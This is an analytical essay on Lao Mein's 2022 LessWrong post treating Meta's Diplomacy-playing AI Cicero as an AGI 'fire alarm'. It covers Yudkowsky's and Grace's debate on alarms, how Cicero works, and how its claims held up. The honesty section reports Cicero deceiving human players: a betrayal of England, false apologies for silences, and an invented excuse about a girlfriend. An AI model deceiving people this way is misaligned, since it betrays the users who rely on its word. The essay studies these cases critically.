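# "Human-level Diplomacy was my fire alarm": the 2022 LessWrong post on Meta's Cicero, and how its claims held up

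## What the post said, and what a "fire alarm" for AGI is

*Human-level Diplomacy was my fire alarm*, by Lao Mein (2022), is a short essay on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, forecasting and the risks of artificial intelligence. It appeared on 23 November 2022, a day after Meta, the company behind Facebook, announced Cicero. Cicero is an AI system that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy against human opponents and exchanges written messages with them. Lao Mein had promised himself to "pull my fire alarm" when an AI reached human level at this game, and he wrote the essay to do so. The alarm was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.

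Lao Mein wrote as an outsider, noting at the top of the post that "AI is my hobby, not my job" and saying in the comments that he worked on genetic tests for cancer. The post received 54 points and 15 comments, five of them his own, while the thread that had announced Cicero to the forum received 93 points and 64 comments. He responded to the alarm by publishing a forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 and moving money into AI stocks. On the forum, this counted as having short "timelines", the term for a person's estimate of how long AGI will take to arrive.

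### Diplomacy and the case for alarm

Allan Calhamer devised Diplomacy in 1954. Seven players each command one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War, on a map with 34 marked territories called supply centres. Each centre a player holds supports one army or fleet, and a player who holds 18 centres wins. The game has no dice and every unit has the same strength, so an attack on a defended territory succeeds only with support from other units, often a neighbour's. Players therefore negotiate before each move, but no rule binds them to their promises. They then write secret orders, which all take effect at once. A good player has to win other people's trust and guess when they are about to break their word. Lao Mein's "open press" is the form most players call full press, in which any two players can exchange private messages in their own words.

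Lao Mein grants at the outset that Meta's engineers built Cicero by joining several modules in a clever way, without a fundamentally new idea or a massive increase in scale. He was surprised by how the modules worked in sequence. Cicero makes a battle plan, discusses it with human players in ordinary English, and changes the plan based on their replies. It does this reliably enough to beat the average human player.

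Cicero's lack of novelty is Lao Mein's main reason for alarm. Computers had already managed chess, Go and art without what he calls the "human spark", and now a system built from existing parts had done the same for negotiation. He thinks AGI may not need the spark either. He suspects that systems like Cicero could reach AGI if they stay coherent over longer periods, and that they could then automate many complex tasks, including AI research. As an example, he walks through how an academic paper gets written.

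The argument depends heavily on that condition about coherence, and Lao Mein gives no evidence for it, even though a research project takes months or years and a game of Diplomacy only hours. In the comments he was more open about where his conviction came from. Watching a system plan, communicate and alter its plan, partly in English, had made him think "oh shit, that's basically how I think", though he added that he did not know how true this was. He vaguely recalled a weaker form of the same feeling from when a general-purpose program learned to play Atari games. He also thought that his younger self, before OpenAI's language model GPT-2 appeared in 2019, would have taken Cicero's results for AGI without hesitation. A machine's resemblance to how someone perceives their own thinking is weak evidence about the machine, but it does explain why this result struck him harder than others had.

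### Why Yudkowsky expected no alarm

Lao Mein does not say where his metaphor comes from, but many LessWrong readers would have known. In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, published an essay arguing that there is no fire alarm for AGI and never will be. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an explainer for newcomers to AI safety, credits that essay with coining the term. It also distinguishes a fire alarm, which is a sign that AI has become highly capable and need not involve any harm, from a "warning shot", which is an incident in which an AI misbehaves or does damage.

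Yudkowsky started from a psychology experiment described in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latane and Darley, 1968), in which students filled out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors told to look unconcerned. In eight other sessions, three real students sat together, and in five of those sessions nobody reacted, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough.

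Groups of three reported the smoke far less often than three people acting independently would. If each person reports it with probability 0.75, the chance that none does is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 1.6%, so someone should have reported it in more than 98% of the groups. The actual share was 38%, according to a passage from the original paper that a commenter quoted under *Beyond fire alarms*, Katja Grace's later essay on the subject.

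Yudkowsky's explanation is what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each student tries to seem calm while glancing at the others to see how they are reacting, and sees only calm faces. In his view, a fire alarm gets people to leave by creating common knowledge, and better evidence of a fire has little to do with it. Everyone knows the alarm is ringing and knows that everyone else knows, so nobody loses face by walking out. He considers smoke coming from under a door a stronger sign of fire than an alarm, and could not recall ever leaving a building because of an alarm when there was a real fire.

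Yudkowsky was arguing against the view that AGI is too far off for useful safety work today and that people can start once it is closer. That plan needs a signal that AGI is close, and he gave several reasons why no usable one would come. The best known are historical. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. If the people doing the work could not see these advances coming, outsiders had even less chance, because when an advance arrives depends on what the best-informed people know, and most observers judge by what they know themselves.

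Two famous surprises can't establish how common surprises are, and Yudkowsky chose these with hindsight. He concedes that people also said "fifty years" when fifty years was right. He claims that the forecast reflects a state of mind, "I don't see how to do this", which feels the same whether the event is two years away or fifty.

He also thought machine learning researchers misjudge how far away AGI is because they go by how hard their current work feels, while their tools keep improving. He estimated that one graduate student in 2017 could do in a week almost anything that the whole field had been able to do with neural networks five years earlier.

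He also suspected that confident long-range forecasts were not based on any model. At one conference, a panel of prominent researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them for the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI would not achieve within two years. After a silence, the panel tentatively suggested a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them and a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best systems at the time scored between 50 and 60%. Within months, a paper reported about 70%.

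Yudkowsky drew a similar lesson from a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. One subset gave even odds that machines would be able to take over every occupation within 121 years, while another gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. He took the gap as proof that the respondents were guessing. The gap is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because the question about all occupations followed a series of questions about single jobs, which may have pushed the answers later.

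He allowed for signs that AGI was coming, but argued that "the smoke under the door is always going to be arguable", so people who want to wait will always have a respectable reason to. The only sign he considered unmistakable was a running AGI.

### General methods or an easy task

People can dispute whether an impressive AI result is evidence that AGI is near, because the result has two possible explanations. AI methods may be more general than people thought, or the task may have been easier. Yudkowsky initially favors the second explanation, because nobody knows in advance which hard-looking tasks have shortcuts, and AI solves those tasks first. The first impressive feats of any period will therefore tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had overestimated most.

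His two examples are Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo, the Go program built by the London company DeepMind. Some people had expected that building a chess champion would require progress towards AGI. Yudkowsky thought Deep Blue's design mainly showed that a computer could master chess with techniques that don't apply to much else. AlphaGo seemed to him to apply fairly general techniques to a special case, so he came to think that available methods would go further towards generality than he had expected, and that the human brain's learning abilities were less hard to match than he had supposed. He still declined to call AlphaGo a ten-year warning, because he wrote that knowing this would require watching a thousand Earths go through the same events and counting the outcomes.

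To take some invented numbers, suppose an observer gives a 20% chance that current methods are general and an independent 20% chance that Diplomacy is easy, and believes that a machine will play well if and only if at least one of these is true. The chance that a machine plays well is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%. Once a machine does play well, the probability that current methods are general rises from 20% to 0.20 ÷ 0.36, or about 56%. If the observer then learns that Diplomacy is easy, that is enough to explain the success, and the probability falls back to 20%.

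Lao Mein's admission that Cicero contains no new ideas can therefore support either side. He concludes that existing techniques can do more than anyone thought, but a sceptic could conclude that Diplomacy, in the form Meta chose, never needed much general intelligence. One commenter argued for the sceptical view by pointing to the years of specialised work behind the system. *On the Diplomacy AI*, another post about Cicero, gives the same two possible explanations, that the techniques worked better than expected or that somebody had worked out why this version of the problem was easier than it seemed.

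In the comments on Lao Mein's post, Jeff Rose wrote that he had at first thought of shortening his AGI timelines, but then decided that Cicero was one more surprising result of existing capabilities rather than an advance on them. Eli Tyre asked whether another such surprise was evidence that general intelligence will also turn out to be a surprising result of existing capabilities. Rose replied that this was too strong. He agreed that it was evidence that general intelligence may be easier than commonly thought, but said there had already been plenty of such evidence in the previous couple of years.

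Tyre's question is a better argument than the one in the post. Saying "that task was easy" becomes less convincing each time, because a set of methods that makes many unrelated tasks easy is hard to distinguish from a general one. But the argument depends on a series of results taken together, and Cicero is only one of them.

### Grace's objection

Grace (2021), who had helped run the survey that Yudkowsky cited, agreed with about half of his essay but rejected the half about alarms. She argued that even fire alarms do not work the way he described. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm also sounds, but the participant sitting among actors stays put. When a Woolworths store in Manchester burned in 1979, ten people died, all of them in the restaurant, where some diners had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace was unsure how far this explains the deaths.

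The rerun is also weak evidence, because using actors coached to ignore a siren reveals little about how ordinary groups behave. Evacuation research provides some of the missing evidence. *Pedestrian behavior during evacuation from road tunnel in smoke condition* describes a test with a bus in a road tunnel. The passengers knew they had joined an evacuation experiment but did not expect smoke. They stayed seated when smoke surrounded the bus, and were visibly alarmed but still seated when a siren began. The first nine got up only after a loudspeaker message told them to leave. That supports Grace's view that people often wait for an instruction, although the siren had been sounding for only fourteen seconds by then. The evidence on the influence of other people favours Yudkowsky. *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited*, a review of the field, cites cinema studies in which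 spectators who stayed in their seats could hold others back.

Grace thinks that real fire alarms work in several ways. They wake people, make an unbearable noise, carry the authority of a landlord or fire brigade, and let nervous people cite something other than their own fear. Most of these effects can come gradually, without a single moment that frees everyone to act. Groups usually respond to danger in steps. One person asks whether anyone else smells smoke, another sniffs and frowns, and a third gets up to look. Grace sees the same pattern in public life. Small groups of worried people pressed the issue of ozone-destroying chemicals until a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences confirmed the danger, and countries later began to ban them. Grace therefore considers the lack of an alarm a poor reason to act on AGI, and thinks people should instead judge the evidence as it comes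 in and correct for their reluctance to look afraid.

The strongest reply came from a commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay. The commenter wrote that alarms may well be rare and that this may be the problem, because societies seldom coordinate before a disaster without a way of creating common knowledge. The examples were Covid-19, the Challenger space shuttle, Chernobyl and global warming. Grace had used Covid as an example of the opposite, a risk that produced abundant caution with no alarm. Both descriptions are fair, and the disagreement is about whether gradual concern arrives in time. Grace partly concedes the point about AI in a footnote, where she says people will act together later than she would like and, she suspects, too late.

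### A private alarm

A person can set a fire alarm for themselves, whatever the merits of alarms for whole societies. Grace described this idea a year before Cicero. Somebody who says in advance "if the alarm goes off, I'll go outside" has a reason to leave when it does, and seems less fearful than somebody who simply runs out. She recommends stating such a trigger beforehand, so that people notice if their standards slip when the moment comes. She worries that they will otherwise be like the frog in slowly heating water, which never finds a particular moment to jump.

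Lao Mein did this, and it addresses one of Yudkowsky's complaints. In MIRI's early years, Yudkowsky learned that people who planned to donate "next year" were often still planning to donate next year when a year had passed. He expected the same of researchers who meant to take up AI safety when AGI was closer. A trigger fixed in advance replaces "later" with a specific event, so people can tell whether it has happened.

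However, Yudkowsky had also asked that people who mean to wait for a trigger be able to produce a schedule of what they will do and when they will start. Lao Mein names the event and roughly estimates the time left, but apart from writing the post, the only response he reports is changing his investments. He never mentions safety work, which Yudkowsky feared people would put off. He also doesn't say when he made the promise or whether he told anyone, so readers have to trust that he set the standard before the result.

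A private alarm also creates no common knowledge, so the post does not contradict Yudkowsky's claim that there will be no public alarm. The comments fit that claim fairly well. Rose wrote that Cicero was not his fire alarm, partly because he did not think the metaphor was a good one. The user "the gears to ascension" replied with a mocking list of earlier alarms: the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark, AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero, perhaps the language model GPT-3, the protein-folding program AlphaFold, AlphaFold 2, and Google's language model PaLM. This user argued that anyone still unconvinced would stay unconvinced until AGI existed.

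Yudkowsky had predicted much the same of the field at large, but the comment also shows how private alarms can be a problem, since nobody else checks an alarm that one person sets and interprets alone. The commenter expected AGI within the year, then added a year later that events had not gone quite as expected. Grace advised anyone who wants a real alarm to choose measurable benchmarks early, measure them carefully, and get people with authority to agree beforehand on how to respond to each result. Human-level Diplomacy was at least measurable, but when Lao Mein posted, the evidence that a machine had reached that level was Meta's own report from the day before.

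## What Cicero did and what its test measured

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), which Meta published in the journal *Science*, explains how Cicero works and how it fared against people. A long supplement, with Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) as corresponding authors, adds the engineering detail and lists every player's score.

Cicero has a planner that chooses moves and a language model that writes messages about those moves. It also has more than a dozen smaller models, most of which check the messages before they go out.

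### One turn of play

In one of the paper's examples, Cicero is playing France and has been fighting England. It asks England, "Do you want to call this fight off?" and suggests that England turn on Russia while France turns on Italy. England agrees to move its fleet out of the English Channel if the French fleet returns to the North Atlantic. Cicero then has to predict what England will actually do.

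Cicero starts with an imitation model, which Meta trained on human games to predict every player's orders from the board, the recent moves and the messages Cicero has seen. False messages can easily distort such a model's predictions when it is used alone. In one position, it gave a probability of about 94% that England would ship an army to Norway. Then Russia thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England had not agreed to this, and the model gave Belgium a probability of 85%. Meta's researchers suspect that the model treated the thanks as a sign of an agreement because people in the training games mostly wrote such thanks after a real one.

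The planner corrects for this by weighing what each player stands to gain. Its method, called piKL, assumes that each player chooses a policy π, meaning a set of probabilities over possible orders, that maximises

U = u(π) − λ × D(π, τ)

Here u is the player's expected score, τ is the imitation model's prediction, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π strays from τ. The number λ sets the penalty for straying. Each order's probability is therefore proportional to τ × exp(Q/λ), where Q is the order's expected score.

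Suppose, with invented numbers, that the imitation model gives England an 80% chance of withdrawing and a 20% chance of attacking, and that attacking would add 0.02 to England's expected score, on a scale where outright victory is worth 1. The predicted chance of an attack rises to about 23% with λ at 0.1, and to about 65% with λ at 0.01. Cicero mixes values of λ from 0.001 to 0.3, so that its forecast allows for both people who play as their messages suggest and people who take any advantage they can get. The forecast gives a promise less weight when breaking it would raise the player's expected score, but Cicero doesn't separately judge whether a message is a lie.

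Cicero runs this calculation separately with each of the other six players, because Diplomacy conversations are private and Italy cannot react to a deal it has not heard about. It then combines the forecasts and looks for its own best orders against them, with a slight preference for orders that fit what it has been saying. At Meta's setting, Cicero still chooses an order that the conversation makes ten times less likely than another if that order adds more than about 0.7 percentage points to its expected score.

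In the example, Cicero predicts with 85% probability that England will withdraw, so it pulls back its fleet and starts moving armies away from the coast. If England had answered that it could not trust France, Cicero would have predicted an English attack with about 90% probability and attacked Edinburgh. In a third version, England also asks France to move its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero then withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies on the coast, because moving them would leave it too exposed.

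The planner needs an estimate of how good each position is, and Cicero learned this by playing against copies of itself. An earlier Meta program, trained by pure self-play, reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy but did badly in games with several humans, because it had developed habits that human allies did not share. Meta therefore kept Cicero's self-play close to human moves. The self-play games included no messages, because simulating conversations would have taken too much computing power, but the human moves that Cicero stayed close to did reflect the deals people had made.

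### From moves to messages

The planner then passes the language model an "intent", which lists orders for Cicero and for the player receiving the message. Cicero's orders are the ones it plans to give at that moment. The recipient's orders are whichever would be best for Cicero among those the recipient is reasonably likely to give. For example, an intent in which Cicero enters Bulgaria with a neighbour's help might produce the message "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

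Meta had to label the messages with intents because human players don't do so themselves. Another model read each conversation up to a given message and guessed what the two players were about to do. Meta trained that model without the 5% of turns in which players seemed most likely to have lied. Before each guess, Meta also added to the conversation an invented exchange in which both players said they had entered their orders. On 194 messages that the researchers labelled by hand, the guesses included the right orders 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler version.

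The language model has 2.7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It learned first from internet text and then from Diplomacy messages. Meta's training data came from 125,261 games that people had played online. Only 40,408 of those games included conversation, with 12.9 million messages in total. Cicero learned about moves from the rest. During training, Meta also gave the model each writer's skill rating. During play, Meta set the rating to the highest of five levels so that Cicero would write like a strong player.

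Even so, the language model often wrote nonsense, such as impossible plans or references to moves that had never happened. Meta trained 16 classifiers to tell real human messages from corrupted ones, such as those with the wrong country or territory swapped in. Cicero rejected a message if any classifier flagged it, which happened to about 53% of candidates in the live games. A further check rejected messages that made Cicero's planned orders look less likely. It caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan but also rejected 24% of the others, and the researchers had only 20 contradictory examples to tune it with.

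A third filter targeted messages that were accurate but unwise, such as one telling a neighbour about a planned attack on them. Cicero estimated how the recipient would respond to each of eight candidate messages and, when the expected results differed enough, discarded the worst three. Word lists blocked insults and words like "timezone" and "internet", because the model had learned to write about a personal life it did not have.

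Cicero repeats its planning whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it submits the orders from its latest plan. To keep up with fast games, Meta used seven machines, one for the conversation with each of the six opponents and one for updating the orders. If each had the eight graphics processors that Brown and colleagues list for one machine, Cicero needed 56 to play a single game. It still took 10 to 30 seconds to write a message.

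### The forty games

Meta entered Cicero in a league on webDiplomacy.net, where it played 40 games against 82 people between 19 August and 13 October 2022. It sent 5,277 messages over 72 hours of play. These were "blitz" games, with five minutes of negotiation per turn, and they stopped after eight game years if nobody had won. The surviving players then shared the score in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres each held. For example, if six survivors held 10, 6, 6, 5, 4 and 3 centres, the leader would get 45% (100 ÷ 222) and a player with 6 centres would get 16%.

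Cicero averaged 25.8% and its opponents 12.4%, which Meta summarised as "more than double the average score" of the humans. The second figure follows from the first, because the seven players share each game's score. If Cicero averages s, the others must average (1 − s)/6, which is 12.4% when s is 25.8%. Cicero needed 25% to score exactly double the others' average, and it exceeded that by 0.8 percentage points. An equal share is 1/7, or 14.3%, and Cicero scored about 1.8 times that.

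Forty games is a small sample for a game with such uneven results. The paper gives no margin of error for the league score, but the supplement gives one of ±1.7 points for Cicero's average over 280 simulated games. If that is a standard error, and games against people vary about as much, the error over 40 games is √7 times larger, or about 4.5 points. Cicero's true average in this league would then probably be between 17% and 35%. That range excludes an equal share of 14.3%, so Cicero very likely was better than the average entrant. It doesn't settle whether Cicero was twice as good, because the score needed for that, about 25%, is near the middle of the range.

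The claim that Cicero ranked in the top 10% applies to participants who played more than one game. Among all 83 competitors, Cicero came 10th, just outside the top 10%. Six of the nine people above it had played only once, and a single lucky game can produce a very high average. Without the 37 people who played once, Cicero ranks 4th of 46. Meta's cut-off is reasonable, but the top-10% result depends on it. Among the 19 competitors with at least five games, Cicero came second to a person who averaged 35% over 11 games, and the gap between them is small enough to be luck.

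Cicero also won an eight-game tournament within the league. Each of the 21 participants could play up to six games, but only six people played five or more. The ranking used the average of each player's best three games, which favours people who enter often and have a few excellent results. First place is therefore weaker evidence of steady strength than the 40-game average.

### The limits of "human-level"

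Meta's project page calls Cicero the first AI "to play at a human level in Diplomacy". The page's summary of the result omits the short turns and the anonymity, both of which *On the Diplomacy AI* mentions in its opening sentence.

The humans in the league varied widely in strength, and 14 of the 82 scored nothing. The 18 regulars, who each played five or more games, averaged 14.4%, weighted by games played, while the other 64 people averaged about 10%. Cicero's score was about 1.8 times the regulars' average, but not all of the regulars were experts, and their individual averages ran from under 3% to 35%. "Human-level" here means well above the middle of one online league.

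Five-minute turns probably helped Cicero too, because it ran all six conversations at once, while a person has to divide the time among them. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that players did not identify Cicero as an AI from its mistakes partly because of time pressure and partly because people sometimes make similar mistakes. They expected formats with longer negotiation to be harder, because players discuss plans in more detail. Cicero was also poorly equipped for long relationships, because it judged a message by its effect on the current turn and did not model how the message might change an alliance later in the game.

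Players could not see usernames in any of the 40 games, so even the two people who played Cicero 11 times each had no way to recognise it and use what they had learned about its habits. In the comments under his post, Lao Mein wrote that anonymity "probably gave CICERO a significant advantage", since most human games show the players' names. He recalled no games with public names in the paper and wondered whether the results with names shown had been less impressive. The paper reports no such games, so nobody can tell from it how large the advantage was.

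His comment also contains some claims that the paper does not support. He wrote that Meta had found the humans more vindictive than was good for them, and that they were top players who had failed to adjust to the format. Neither the paper nor the supplement includes the remark about vindictiveness, and the scores show that many of the players were far from the top.

Players also did not know that they might be facing a machine in those games. The website had told its users only that it took part in AI research, and Meta informed the participants after the study had ended. The researchers kept the bot secret because some players in their earlier tests, which had no conversation, had tried to find the bot in order to attack it. Noam Brown of Meta said in Popular Science's *Meta's new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world* that people had struggled to identify that earlier bot and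 that it still came first in its league. The magazine added that the team did not think Cicero could avoid detection if players questioned it in ordinary language.

Keeping Cicero's identity secret made the test a fairer measure of skill, but the test doesn't show how Cicero would do against people trying to spot it. No player said during a game that they thought they were facing an AI, though one voiced a suspicion afterwards. This is a weaker result than passing a Turing test, in which the judges know that one of the parties may be a machine and try to work out which.

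### How much the conversation contributed

Winning games is also an indirect measure of negotiation, since a player with excellent tactics could do well while negotiating badly. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), a study of Cicero, makes this criticism of Meta's evaluation. Jonathan Gratch, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California who studies negotiating programs, raised a similar doubt within days of the announcement. He called the work impressive in USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022), but questioned how much the dialogue had contributed compared with the planning. Cicero seemed to him to be "saying a lot of crap", because experts had rated about 10% of its messages as inconsistent with its plan or the state of the game.

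The rating behind that figure covered one message in each of 126 situations. Sixteen messages (12.7%) did not fit the state of the game and nine (7.1%) did not fit Cicero's plan. Depending on how many had both faults, between 13% and 20% had at least one, so "about 10%" is slightly too low. But the experts rated the messages before filtering, and the ones that human opponents received should have been better. The raters were also two of the paper's authors, who had picked the situations for being interesting. They did not know which version of the model had written each message, so their ratings are more useful for comparing versions than for measuring how often Cicero sent nonsense in play. Messages from a language model that saw only the conversation fitted the state of the game 62% of the time, compared with 87% for the version given the board and the intents.

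Simulated games give some support to Gratch's doubt. Against six bots that imitated human play, Cicero's average score was 32.0%, compared with 13.7% for a silent version. Talking helped, but the content of the messages hardly mattered. Cicero scored no lower without intents (35.5%) or without the nonsense filters (35.8%), and its score rose to 50.4% when it sent about four times as many messages. The bots had learned that people who write a lot of friendly messages tend to be allies, so Cicero could easily win them over by sending more. Brown and colleagues point this out themselves and warn that such bots may be a poor test of dialogue. Against six copies of Cicero, extra talk made little difference.

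The best evidence comes from the games with people. Support for another player's move works only if that player makes the move. Cicero was involved in 2.6 such successful pairings per game, compared with 3.5 for human players. The orders it had planned at the start of each turn, before anyone had spoken, would have produced 2.1. Conversation therefore improved Cicero's coordination by about a quarter, but it still coordinated much less than the people it was beating. This suggests that much of its strength came from choosing good moves. League games with a silent Cicero would have answered Gratch's question more directly, but Meta did not report any.

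### Checking the post's description

Lao Mein was right that Cicero outmatched the average human player, at least in fast, anonymous games in this league. He was also right about scale. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-playing AI*, another forum post, compares Cicero's 2.7 billion parameters with the 175 billion of OpenAI's GPT-3, released two years earlier. Meta used substantial hardware, 256 graphics processors, to train the language model on Diplomacy, but the model itself was not unusually large.

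The claim that Cicero contained no fundamentally new idea is harder to judge, but it is fair if the stress falls on "fundamentally". A commenter in *Meta AI announces Cicero*, the forum's announcement thread, also doubted that the paper introduced new techniques. Most of the parts already existed. Game programs such as AlphaZero had combined planning with self-play, other researchers had filtered the output of language models, and members of the same team had published piKL earlier in 2022. Meta's own contributions were real advances in engineering. It used planned moves to control what a language model writes, and it developed a form of self-play that accounts for deals made in private. Gratch credited Cicero with two innovations, tying its messages to a plan and keeping its words and moves within human convention. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-playing AI* said that much the same two features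 might be new but probably were not.

His account of Cicero discussing a plan and changing it in response to replies is also accurate, but Cicero planned its orders and messages only one turn at a time. For later turns, it added a short forecast of what people would usually do, without searching for better moves. The post's route from Cicero to AGI depended on such systems staying coherent for much longer, a problem Cicero's designers had largely avoided.

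## How Meta's claims fared in later tests

Meta released Cicero's code, which let outsiders test how much its conversation contributed to its wins. A team from the University of Maryland, Princeton, the University of Sydney and the University of Southern California did so in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, to check press reports that Cicero was adept at negotiation and could pass as human.

### Negotiation

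In the first experiment, copies of Cicero played all seven countries in 180 games. In each game, three copies could send messages and the other four could not. The three sent messages in ordinary English in 60 games, and in another 60 only their messages about moves got through. In the remaining 60, the software replaced their messages with random ones from old human games, which looked plausible but had no useful content.

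The researchers then estimated how many supply centres each condition was worth. A copy playing France finished with 2.8 more centres than one playing Russia, the median country (95% interval 2.0 to 3.6). The best form of communication, messages about moves only, added 0.2 centres compared with random messages (−0.5 to 0.9). The researchers describe the first effect as 14 times the second. That ratio is uncertain because the smaller effect could be zero, but even 0.9 centres, the top of its interval, is less than a third of the 2.8-centre advantage of playing France.

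People may respond to messages differently than copies of Cicero do, so the team also ran 24 games with humans. They recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each game had two to four human players, and Cicero filled the other seats. In total, the humans played for more than 200 player-hours. Turns lasted ten minutes, twice as long as in Meta's league.

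Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it also held 99 of the 168 seats. If it had been only as good as the humans, it would have won about 14 games on average, and 20 or more about one time in a hundred, so it was very probably the stronger player. Its lead varied by country, averaging 7.9 centres to the humans' 1.0 as Austria but only 4.1 to 3.9 as Italy.

To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned orders before each round of talks, and took Cicero's plans from its logs. Software then identified the moves players proposed in their messages. An attempt counted as successful if the recipient made a proposed move that had not been in their plan. The software also looked for broken commitments, where players said they would make a move and then did not. Humans and Cicero both tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages, but their results differed.

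| Sender and recipient | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Human to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to human | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

People were about twice as successful as Cicero at changing another person's plan. Some of that gap may come from prejudice, because the players knew a bot was in the game and may have ignored suggestions they thought came from it. Cicero also tends to propose moves the recipient is already likely to make, which this measure doesn't count as persuasion. The figures on commitments are rougher, because when the researchers checked a sample, only about half of the broken commitments the software flagged were real.

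Lao Mein was most impressed that Cicero altered its plans after talking to people, so the 8.6% figure matters for his argument. Human suggestions did change Cicero's plans, but less than half as often as they changed human players' plans. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero "doesn't significantly react to what other players are saying". He credited its success to the amount of Diplomacy it had seen.

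Players also guessed which of their opponents were bots. The researchers graded the guesses with an F-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of accusations that were correct with the share of bots that players identified. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end, and reached 0.77 among people who had never faced Cicero. The researchers concluded that humans can reliably identify Cicero.

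The final score is weaker evidence than it looks, because about two-thirds of each person's opponents were Cicero. If the score measures how well players detected bots, someone who accused every opponent of being a bot would have scored about 0.8. The stronger evidence is that people who had already played against Cicero did better than newcomers. Cicero had passed as human in Meta's league, where nobody knew to look for a bot, and Meta never claimed that it would fool people who were checking.

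### Honesty

In its paper, Meta described Cicero's dialogue as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, a co-author, went further and said Cicero would "never intentionally backstab", although it sometimes changed its mind.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues searched the game transcripts and disagreed in *AI Deception*, a 2023 survey published in *Patterns* the following year. In their main example, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany that Germany would invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind cannot explain the promise to England, because Cicero made it after settling the plan with Germany. Cicero won that game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

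Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, describes its habits differently in Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of stories about unexpected AI behaviour. He says Cicero generally did not lie about its plans. When it was about to attack someone, an honest message would have revealed the attack, so its filter for unwise messages rejected every candidate and Cicero sent nothing. On the next turn it quite often apologised and said it had not seen the player's message in time. Players often forgave the move as an understandable mistake and kept working with Cicero.

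Zijlstra's account supports Meta's claim about Cicero's plans, but Cicero's apology was false. Meta had tied Cicero's messages to the moves it was planning for the current turn, but this did not cover its explanations for past silence. Park and colleagues report an odder lie that the same gap allowed. After a ten-minute technical failure, a player asked Cicero where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

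The promise to England is harder to explain. *we need to talk about cicero*, a later forum post, considers whether Cicero could have replanned between messages, so that each message matched its plan when it was sent. It accepts that this is technically possible but argues that it is a poor defence, since something that changes every few messages hardly counts as an intention. The transcript could also be the result of a faulty message that the filters missed.

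Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others for some purpose other than telling the truth, which avoids the question of intention. The false apology fits this definition well, because Cicero used it repeatedly and it helped keep allies. Gwern, an independent writer on AI, had argued similarly in the forum's announcement thread in 2022 that honesty is a property of the whole system, so a planner and a language model that each look honest can together form a player who betrays people.

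Meta did not contest the examples. It told the news agency AFP that Cicero was "purely a research project" and that it had no plans to use the research in its products (Taipei Times, 2024). Meta thus addressed the danger to the public but did not defend its original claim about Cicero's honesty.

Park and colleagues call Cicero "an expert liar", whereas May said that it struggles to be "really convincing or duplicitous", but the two teams studied different things. Park and colleagues looked for clear cases of deception and found several, but didn't measure how common it was or compare it with human play. May's team counted broken promises about specific moves and compared Cicero with the people in the same games. The team's software would probably miss either a promise to help if a third country attacks or a false excuse, because neither commits Cicero to a particular order.

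The human players also reported telling 273 lies to Cicero and 45 to each other. The researchers give these as 3.7% and 0.6% of all human messages, but people sent Cicero more than twice as many messages as they sent each other. Lies made up about 5.3% of the messages people sent to Cicero and 2.0% of those they sent to each other. No comparable figure exists for Cicero, which could not label its own lies. Players suspected that 14.4% of its messages and 7.1% of those from humans were lies, but their suspicions are poor evidence, since they identified only five of the 45 lies that other people told them.

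The claim that Cicero was "largely honest" is therefore defensible for its promises about moves, which seem to have been at least as reliable as those of the human players. The claim that it would "never intentionally backstab" is true only if a betrayal counts as unintentional when Cicero replanned just after making the promise, and few of the betrayed players would accept that. Calling Cicero an "expert liar" also goes too far, because a handful of striking transcripts cannot establish expertise.

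### Hand-built parts or scale

In November 2022, LessWrong users were more interested in whether Cicero showed anything about AI in general. Much of the argument was about whether AI improves mainly through scaling, meaning larger models, more data and more computing power, and much less through clever design.

Under Lao Mein's post, the commenter delton137 argued that Cicero pointed away from AGI. Drawing on an overview by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, delton137 stressed the special effort Cicero had required, including three years of work by a team and expert labels on thousands of outputs. Delton137 thought that even a small rule change would probably require retraining the whole system, and doubted that Cicero would cope with slower games. The later games with ten-minute turns partly address that doubt, though ten minutes is still short for Diplomacy.

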